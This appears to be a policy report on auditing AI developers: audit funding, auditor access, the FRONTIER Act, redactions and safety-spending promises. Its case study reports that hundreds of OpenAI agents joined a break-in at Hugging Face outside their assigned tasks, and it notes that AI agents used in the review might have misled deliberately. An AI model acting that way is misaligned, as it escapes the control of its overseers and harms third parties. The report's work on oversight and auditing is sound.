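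Elections can push an attorney general towards a popular lawsuit or away from an unpopular one. An attorney general who wants a company to stay in the state also has a reason not to press it too hard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but his 2025 agreement with the company combined safety commitments with a promise to keep its headquarters in California.

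Few attorneys general employ people who can judge a frontier model. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, summarizing the Hugging Face attack in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model that the company was testing internally. A mistake in a press release proves little about the office's lawyers, but this one matters because several duties in the AI laws depend on whether a developer has released a model. Offices can hire experts for a case, as Delaware's did for OpenAI's restructuring, but the firm it hired, Moelis, advised on finance, not AI.

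### Candour and prosecution

An auditor needs staff to talk freely about mistakes, which is harder when a prosecutor may use what they say against their employer. OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times now appears in California's complaint. Bonta was entitled to use it, and the public had good reason to know. But lawyers for other developers may advise them to count fewer incidents or describe them more vaguely.

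Even if a prosecutor were called an auditor, employees who know that their answers could be used to prosecute them might ask for a lawyer before answering the first question. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case, since the government had not brought that case merely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

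Keeping auditors and prosecutors completely apart would also be a mistake, since the Brazilian study suggests that audits work largely through consequences such as prosecution.

Under a useful compromise in American aviation, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA, which can penalise pilots, generally may not use these reports as evidence against them unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator.

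An AI auditor could similarly keep interview notes confidential but report serious breaches to the attorney general, who would then have to gather evidence independently. The attorney general would lose some cases they could have won with the notes, but that may be acceptable if engineers tell the auditor about problems they would hide from a prosecutor.

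## Who pays the auditor, what it may see and what it may publish

The public gains little from an engineer's candour with an auditor if the developer can drop the auditor, withhold records that would confirm the engineer's account, or edit the report. A contract can allow all three and still call the auditor "independent". That label is therefore less useful than knowing who pays the auditor and can stop paying, what the auditor may see, and who decides what it publishes.

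### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat's courts required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. Still, plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken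 them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
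- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The changes cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

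Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A legislature that copied the central pool but left out the repeat measurements would be guessing that the pool produced the results.

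Repeat measurements would also be harder at an AI developer. Two inspectors who sample the same pipe a week apart should get similar readings. Some of an AI auditor's tasks are like this, such as running a test on a fixed version of a model or counting the people who can copy its weights. But two honest assessors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment would be less effective too, because with five developers and three assessors, every assessor would soon have worked with every developer.

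### Inspecting the auditors

American listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement Congress kept when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the files support the firm's opinions. Some foreign governments, including China's, refused for years to let the inspectors in. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that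 a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Inspection has not solved the underlying problem. The auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits that PCAOB staff reviewed in 2023 and about 39 per cent of those reviewed in 2024. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these firms fell short despite having detailed standards, decades of practice and a regulator that reads their files. AI auditors paid by their clients would start without such standards or experience.

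The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments, but doesn't set a minimum number or require random selection. In Gujarat, by contrast, every auditor in the new system knew that any reading had a one in five chance of being repeated.

### Where the money could come from

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay their own auditors. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It also bars the developer from making the payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. A developer therefore could not offer a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different auditor the next year.

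The section on IVOs, the licensed assessors, contains no matching ban on payment by results. It leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. That seems backwards, because an adequacy assessment depends more on the assessor's judgement, so payment could influence it more.

A levy on developers would remove the client's power to stop paying. The bill already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of running a federal register of them, and Congress could use a similar fee to fund a pool for assessments. Suppose that a thorough assessment costs $20 million a year. A very large developer, as the bill defines it, has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The levy would come to

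$20 million ÷ $3.3 billion ≈ 0.6 per cent

of that spending. Cost is therefore a weak objection, and the bigger worry is control of the pool. The PCAOB lives mainly on a levy on listed companies, with a budget of about $400 million in 2025, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve that budget. An official who controlled an AI audit pool could reward lenient assessors as easily as a developer could, unless a fixed formula set the fees and chance decided the assignments.

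Taxpayers could pay instead, as they do for the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would then have no direct control over the auditor's funding, but a legislature could cut it if the auditor angered legislators' allies, as a House committee tried to do with the US Government Accountability Office in 2025. A levy set in law might be somewhat safer because legislators wouldn't have to approve it every year.

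Philanthropic donors already fund much of the independent work. METR, one of the two non-profits that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments. In 2024, donors committed about $17 million to it through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Donors can support unpopular work that no company would pay for. But they can also stop giving, and they don't have to explain to the public which developers METR should examine next.

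METR accepts free computing from the companies. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI during the Hugging Face review. METR discloses the credits, which are not income, but the researchers could hardly have read the material without them. A company that could withdraw computing halfway through a review would have much the same influence over the reviewer as one that could withdraw a fee.

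Given the Gujarat results, a levy combined with random assignment and repeat checks is the best-supported arrangement for AI audits. Independent funding doesn't guarantee access to records, though. Sweden paid for Kroll's inquiry into Mozambique's secret loans, and the companies that had borrowed the money still refused to hand over records.

### How much access is enough?

Developers usually prefer to limit outsiders to sending a model questions and reading its answers. Auditors often also want to see the numbers that the model's hidden layers compute while producing an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much that extra access helps and whether an auditor without it could compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power.

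Their result is a set of measurements and not a theorem. They trained many small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit task, and gave each probe a different mix of resources. For each mix they recorded

P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score that any probe design reached

where ℓ is the level of access to the model, n the number of questions or answers the auditor can use, and p the size of the probe, which stands for computing power. If two mixes give the same P, the auditor can trade one resource for another at no loss. A company that refused to open its model could then offer more questions in exchange.

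The method assumes that researchers can see everything inside the model and already know the right answers, such as which replies were lies. A real auditor has neither advantage, so Goyal and colleagues intend the method for laboratory studies that could inform the rules for audits. A cleverer probe might do better with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

One task was to detect lies told by four language models whose weights are public. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The average scores were roughly as follows.

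| Transcripts available | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Each further layer improved the result by 0.01 or less, which suggests a possible compromise: the developer could open one layer and keep the rest private. This would have worked poorly for Mistral, one of the four models, because deeper layers kept improving the result.

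The result was starker in a different task, where a hypothetical dishonest developer answered an auditor's question with the model's response to some other input. A probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of questions. It improved only with access further inside the model. For an auditor who suspects the company of cheating, more data may therefore not make up for limited access. However, these models were tiny classifiers, and nobody has shown that the finding holds for a frontier model.

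Access mattered least for measuring fairness, defined here as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The final outputs already contain that information, so extra questions and computing helped the probes more than access did.

The lie detectors also did poorly on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their training data was lies the models had been instructed to tell, and with full access and the most data they scored 0.99 on lies of that kind. On other kinds they averaged only 0.67, and for some kinds extra access made them worse. The lies that worry people most are ones that nobody told the model to tell, so an auditor who reported only the 0.99 would badly mislead the public.

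The experiments did not cover interviews or company logs, which will matter more for many audits, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to logs. The results still give lawmakers a good reason to specify in the statute what access an auditor gets, because an auditor who can question a model only 50 times a day, on an ordinary customer's terms, has access that is useless for most purposes.

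### Access clauses in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs a broad right to timely access to records, staff and systems. It does not specify how many questions they may ask a model or how much computing they may use. It also lets developers impose security restrictions, which differ in a way the drafters may not have intended.

| | Yearly compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
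| Reasons for restrictions | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Limits on the restrictions | None stated | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Examples in the text | Bans on taking notes, copying or removing material; review on the developer's premises only | None |
| What the report must disclose | The nature of the information that the auditor reviewed | Any material limit on scope, access or information |
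| Who must keep the evidence | No rule; the developer keeps the full report | The developer and the IVO, for at least five years |

A ban on copying makes sense for model weights, which a thief could use immediately. Applied to a thousand pages of incident logs, the same ban would force an auditor to work from memory, without notes. A second auditor repeating the work would also have to rely on whatever records the developer had kept. The compliance auditor need not list such restrictions, so readers of the report might never learn of them.

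The IVO clause is better, but its list of reasons looks too short. An IVO might handle test results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon. The developer's protocols should protect such results for national security reasons, but the July text would allow this only if the results also counted as a trade secret or confidential business information.

A developer that refused access outright would face a penalty under either clause. The harder cases will be slow access and access on terms that make the material difficult to use.

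### Six days at OpenAI

The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how access works without a statute. OpenAI, the company under review, chose all the reviewers. It admitted Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. It also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

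OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. On that visit, the three researchers worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, in mid-August, it gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300, more than four times what they would have seen if the review had ended on schedule.

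They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received a copy of the agents' message board. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the internal model behind most of the attack and that its own researchers could not query it either.

Computing mattered as much as the paper on access suggests. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read most of them. OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute to 400 million by the last visit. But the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5 per cent of the attackers had also run on. The researchers caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. With their own budget, they could have paid for a rival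 company's model, but OpenAI might well have objected to sending its private transcripts to a competitor's computers.

OpenAI also set the dates, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts they saw came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions concerned what the agents did and why. They excluded the questions a regulator would most want answered, which were how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its internal investigation was any good.

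OpenAI gave outsiders more access than most companies would have, and the researchers praised its openness. They learned a great deal in six days, but only because OpenAI agreed each time to renew their access.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood review, and Balesni had also helped investigate the hack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, sets out both sides.

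Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang's dismissal concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

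OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's 9 October statement that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests their contact with the group was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI has kept the details private, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

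The dismissals may discourage staff from talking to auditors even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The three said in their open letter that former colleagues were already more wary. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will tend to avoid all of them. OpenAI has good reason to stop leaks, and a clear written rule on what staff may tell auditors would do that better than leaving them to guess.

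A statute could settle some of this by making it lawful for staff to answer an auditor's questions. The FRONTIER Act's access clauses cover "personnel" but do not specify whether a manager or company lawyer may sit in on interviews. If a company lawyer is taking notes, an engineer is unlikely to tell the auditor about an objection that a manager ignored.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the contract talks that followed, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal their trade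 secrets, including to rivals.

Their proposed remedies covered more than the text of reports. One would have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and another would stop an evaluator placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. This ban is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could quickly use up the small supply of qualified assessors.

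Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about editorial control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position on some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

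OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, such a clause gives it something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

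Anthropic's exception for new firms is the most troubling part of either reply. A new evaluator has no reputation to protect it and badly needs the client, so it is least able to resist a request to soften a finding. Reviewers still learning how Anthropic's models work may make mistakes, but a right to comment would let the company point these out without letting it block a report. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation.

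The METR and Redwood report shows how such terms work when both sides behave fairly well. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is worth copying because a company cannot easily bury a finding if the auditor may say publicly that something important is missing.

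Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They said this influenced their decisions as they drafted and edited, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not depend on invitations and could write more freely.

### Redactions under the bill

The FRONTIER Act would let the developer redact an IVO's assessment before publishing it, but only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal information. The published version would have to describe what kind of material was removed and why.

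The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" needs a tighter definition. An adequacy assessment is mostly about such mechanisms, so a developer could try to redact the most important parts of the report by claiming to protect its safeguards.

The federal attorney general, the Under Secretary and states that opt in can challenge a redaction as too broad. During the 30-day review, the Under Secretary may read the full report in private. If the IVO's report arrives on 1 March, the developer must publish by 31 March, and a state that objects on 1 April might wait until 1 May for a decision. The bill does not specify what must happen if the Under Secretary agrees with the state, but a developer that left an improper redaction in place would presumably breach its duty to publish.

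The IVO cannot ask for this review, and neither can a journalist, a customer or someone the model has harmed. They also cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the assessments and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives, because the bill exempts them. The public would depend on officials to notice that too much was missing and be willing to object.

The review is also limited to IVO assessments. For the yearly compliance audits, the developer must justify its redactions, keep the removed material for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but the bill gives no official a procedure for challenging the redactions. Another clause allows the Under Secretary and the attorney general to see the audit report in redacted form on request. Congress would need to reconcile the two clauses, preferably by requiring the unredacted version.

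The duty to publish applies to an IVO's regular assessments, but not to its opinion on whether the developer's response was good enough, or to the supplemental reports it must write when an earlier finding no longer holds. A reassuring assessment published in March could stay on a company's website after the IVO withdrew its conclusion in April, and readers would have no way of knowing. This is worse than excessive redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing.

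### Trade secrets, misuse and the public

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A rival that learned how a developer trained a model could save months of work, and investors would have less reason to fund the developer's next model. The public also has an interest in keeping secret the exact steps that defeated a safeguard, because publishing them would help attackers.

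These reasons justify much less secrecy than companies tend to ask for. Suppose an auditor gets past a model's protections against biological misuse in 40 of 100 attempts. The prompts that worked should stay confidential, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. The success rate gives an attacker little practical help, and a hospital or government deciding whether to use the model would want to know it. Security researchers already handle software flaws roughly this way, often giving the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

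Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety, because the same fact can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some context about how its internal model had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. That context might have interested a competitor, but it might also have helped explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. Neither the developer nor an auditor who depends on it for work is well placed to decide whether to disclose such information. An official who can read the full text is a better choice, provided the official must give reasons and the auditor can request a ruling.

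## Whether safety spending and safety promises can be audited

An auditor who can read every file and publish freely still needs a definite standard to check against. Accounting standards provide one for a company's profits, but nobody has written an equivalent for an AI developer's safety spending. Many safety promises are also worded so loosely that a company and its critics can reasonably disagree about what they mean.

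### Why there is no standard figure

Safety-relevant spending covers money, compute and staff time, and even the staff are hard to count. Suppose a developer has 40 people in a safety department and 200 engineers elsewhere who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. The company could truthfully report 40 safety staff if it counts only the department, 60 if it converts the engineers' hours to full-time positions, or 240 if it counts everyone who does any safety work.

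Reorganisations also make safety spending harder to count. When the leaders of one OpenAI safety team quit in May 2024, the company moved the remaining researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That may have spread safety work more widely, but it also removed a separate budget that an auditor could have looked up.

Some research makes a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this technique among the current ways to align AI, but the technique also helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. In the same announcement, OpenAI set the goal of building an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, which could presumably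 do other AI research too. Computer security also serves two purposes, keeping model weights from criminals and trade secrets from rivals.

A company's figure for safety compute depends on whether it reports what it allocated or what its safety teams used, even though machine logs make compute look easier to count. A team with a budget of 1,000 chips for a month may use only 600, perhaps because another team borrowed the rest. It may also get older chips that do a third of the work of new ones.

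Government statisticians have dealt with a similar problem in measuring what industry spends on protecting the environment. They generally count an activity if protection is its main purpose. When a factory buys a cleaner machine that it also needs for production, they count only the extra cost over an ordinary machine.

The main-purpose rule would leave AI developers a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to make its models more capable, 20 to monitor them for dangerous behaviour, and 30 for training that improves both capability and safety. Its safety share is 13 per cent (20 ÷ 150) if it classes that training as capability work and 33 per cent (50 ÷ 150) if it classes the training as safety work.

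The extra-cost rule is more promising for individual safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent more compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Developers rarely publish such figures. An auditor could check this one by running the same job with the monitoring on and off, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. The figure is easy to misread because it is measured against the compute a job uses without monitoring. If a job takes 100 units and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for a sixth of the 120 units used. The figure also doesn't cover OpenAI's other safety work.

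### What companies disclose now

Company accounts show little about safety spending. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new rule will require listed companies to break down their main expenses into categories such as pay and depreciation. Investors could then see how much of a listed developer's research spending went on pay, but not what the researchers worked on.

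OpenAI's non-profit parent also files public tax forms. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). These grants went to outsiders, so the figures don't cover what the company spent on making its own models safe. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that the forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or how far those activities served its charitable mission.

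OpenAI is a public benefit corporation and has to report on the benefits it provides, but its board decides what to include, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The closest figure to a total for its safety spending is the "low double-digit percentage" of compute for alignment that Jason Kwon gave the Australian committee, but he did not define it.

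Even a promise to spend a stated sum can be unclear. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged at least $1 billion for health, AI resilience and other causes. WTOP News reported that the foundation would give the money as grants "over the next year", while Observer reported that it would invest the money "this year". An auditor would have to find out whether the deadline was December 2026 or March 2027, and whether an investment counted as a grant. The foundation's larger pledge of $25 billion, made in October 2025, had no time frame.

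### The spending figure in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts attributable to "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This definition puts security and evaluation, which include much of what people mean by safety work, in the same total as training.

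The bill uses this total only to decide which companies it covers. A developer would meet the spending threshold for the top tier whether it spent $10 billion on training and nothing on evaluation, or $7 billion on training and $3 billion on security and evaluation. Counting safety spending toward the total could slightly discourage safety work. A developer with enough revenue and $9.8 billion in other development costs would need a licensed assessor if it spent another $200 million on evaluation, but not if it skipped the evaluation. Few companies are likely to be that close to the threshold.

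An auditor also could not copy the total from a company's accounts, because the bill counts money when a company pays or incurs it, even if the accounts spread the cost over several years. A $3 billion payment for training chips would therefore presumably count in full at once. The list of activities leaves out running a model for customers, so it is unclear whether monitoring a released model would count as "security".

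The bill contains no separate figure for safety. Developers do not have to disclose safety spending in their safety frameworks, in the transparency reports they publish with new models or in their registration statements. The registration statement does not even have to include the total that determines whether the company is covered. The yearly compliance auditor would have a clear reason to examine safety spending only if the developer's framework included a spending promise. An IVO has broader grounds to examine it, because it assesses "governance policies and practices", and an under-resourced safety team would be relevant to whether those are adequate.

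### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised "this effort" 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", and later in the announcement said it would dedicate that compute over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The new team was its main bet, but it expected many teams to contribute. This work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

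The words "secured to date" matter most. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and set aside 20. If its stock later grew to 1,000 units, the same 20 would be

20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 per cent

of the new total. Anyone who remembered the promise as "20 per cent of OpenAI's compute" would expect 200 units. OpenAI could keep its word and still give safety a shrinking share every year.

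The timing was vague too. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the amount, and gave three possible readings of the promise. The table applies them to the same example, with 100 units representing one year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact split in the last row is only an illustration.

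| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

If safety researchers received one unit in the first year, that was a twentieth of the amount promised under the first reading and the full amount under the last.

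About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

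Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. One source disagreed with the others about when the trouble began, but they all agreed about the shortfall, and Leike's public account fits theirs.

Senators then asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 per cent of its compute to safety research or, if it wasn't, what percentage it did dedicate (Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*). Kwon replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman restated the promise in different wording the next day, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

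| | Share of what? | For what? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment, in addition to existing safety work | Within four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute that OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Over several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | "Safety efforts across the entire company" | Not stated |

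OpenAI can fairly say that it always expected several teams to contribute. The change in purpose is harder to defend, because in the 2023 text OpenAI treated the safety of current products as separate work. Under the 2024 versions, compute that OpenAI would have used anyway to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests could count towards the 20 per cent.

OpenAI seems to have broken the spirit of the promise, since it gave its "chief basic research bet" so little compute. It is less clear that OpenAI broke the letter of the promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams may have done work that counts. In May 2024 a careful auditor could have reported how much compute the Superalignment team had received and how many of its requests managers had refused, but could not have concluded that OpenAI had missed its target.

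To reach a conclusion in 2027, an auditor would need a list of the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, including capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. The auditor would also need usage logs labelled by project, and would have to inspect a sample of the projects to check the labels. This would not be technically difficult if OpenAI kept the records, but the auditor would still have to choose between 20 units and 80. Applying INTOSAI's requirement that audit criteria be complete and understandable would have exposed that gap on the day of the announcement.

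### Quotas and relabelling

Some researchers want AI developers to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting at Ditchley Park in England called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

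A third is a large demand, but its size depends on what counts as safety spending. The developer in the earlier example would either just meet the quota or miss it by 20 percentage points, depending on how its 30 units of mixed training are classified.

One objection to a spending quota is that spending measures effort rather than safety. A developer could spend a third of its budget on research that leads nowhere, while another could adopt a cheap safeguard that works. If OpenAI found a way to halve the cost of its monitoring without missing more dangerous behaviour, its safety spending would fall and nobody would be worse off. A quota would push it to spend the savings on other work it could classify as safety.

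Research on tax incentives suggests that companies relabel spending to meet a quota. China gave large tax cuts to firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research and development, between 3 and 6 per cent depending on the firm's size. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that firms reported much more research as a result, but that some had reclassified other expenses as research, which accounted for an estimated 24 per cent or so of reported research spending.

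That estimate is also partly reassuring, because most of the reported spending was real. But relabelling might be easier for an AI developer than for a Chinese manufacturer, which had to pass off office costs as research. The developer could report training as safety spending when it serves safety only in part.

When a developer has promised its safety team a specific amount of compute, such as 20 units, a compliance auditor can check whether the team got it without judging whether it made anyone safer. Changes in spending can also give an early warning. A developer that halved its safety team's compute two months before a major release should have to explain the cut to its board, even if the model passed every test.

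Outside assessors can also examine results. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of the assessments. The findings would be more useful alongside a spending figure, since a weak safeguard calls for a different remedy if the team behind it was short of compute than if it had plenty and chose a bad method.

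On balance, the evidence favours making developers publish a consistently defined figure for safety spending over setting a minimum. Companies that want to look responsible would still be somewhat tempted to relabel other spending as safety, but they gain less from exaggerating when no legal threshold depends on the figure. If they had to recalculate earlier years whenever they changed their method, a sudden jump in reported safety spending would be easy to trace.

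### Scoring promises from public documents

Most safety promises don't include a number. The most thorough attempt to score them is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models, protecting their weights and researching risks to society.

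Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
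| Google | 76.7% |
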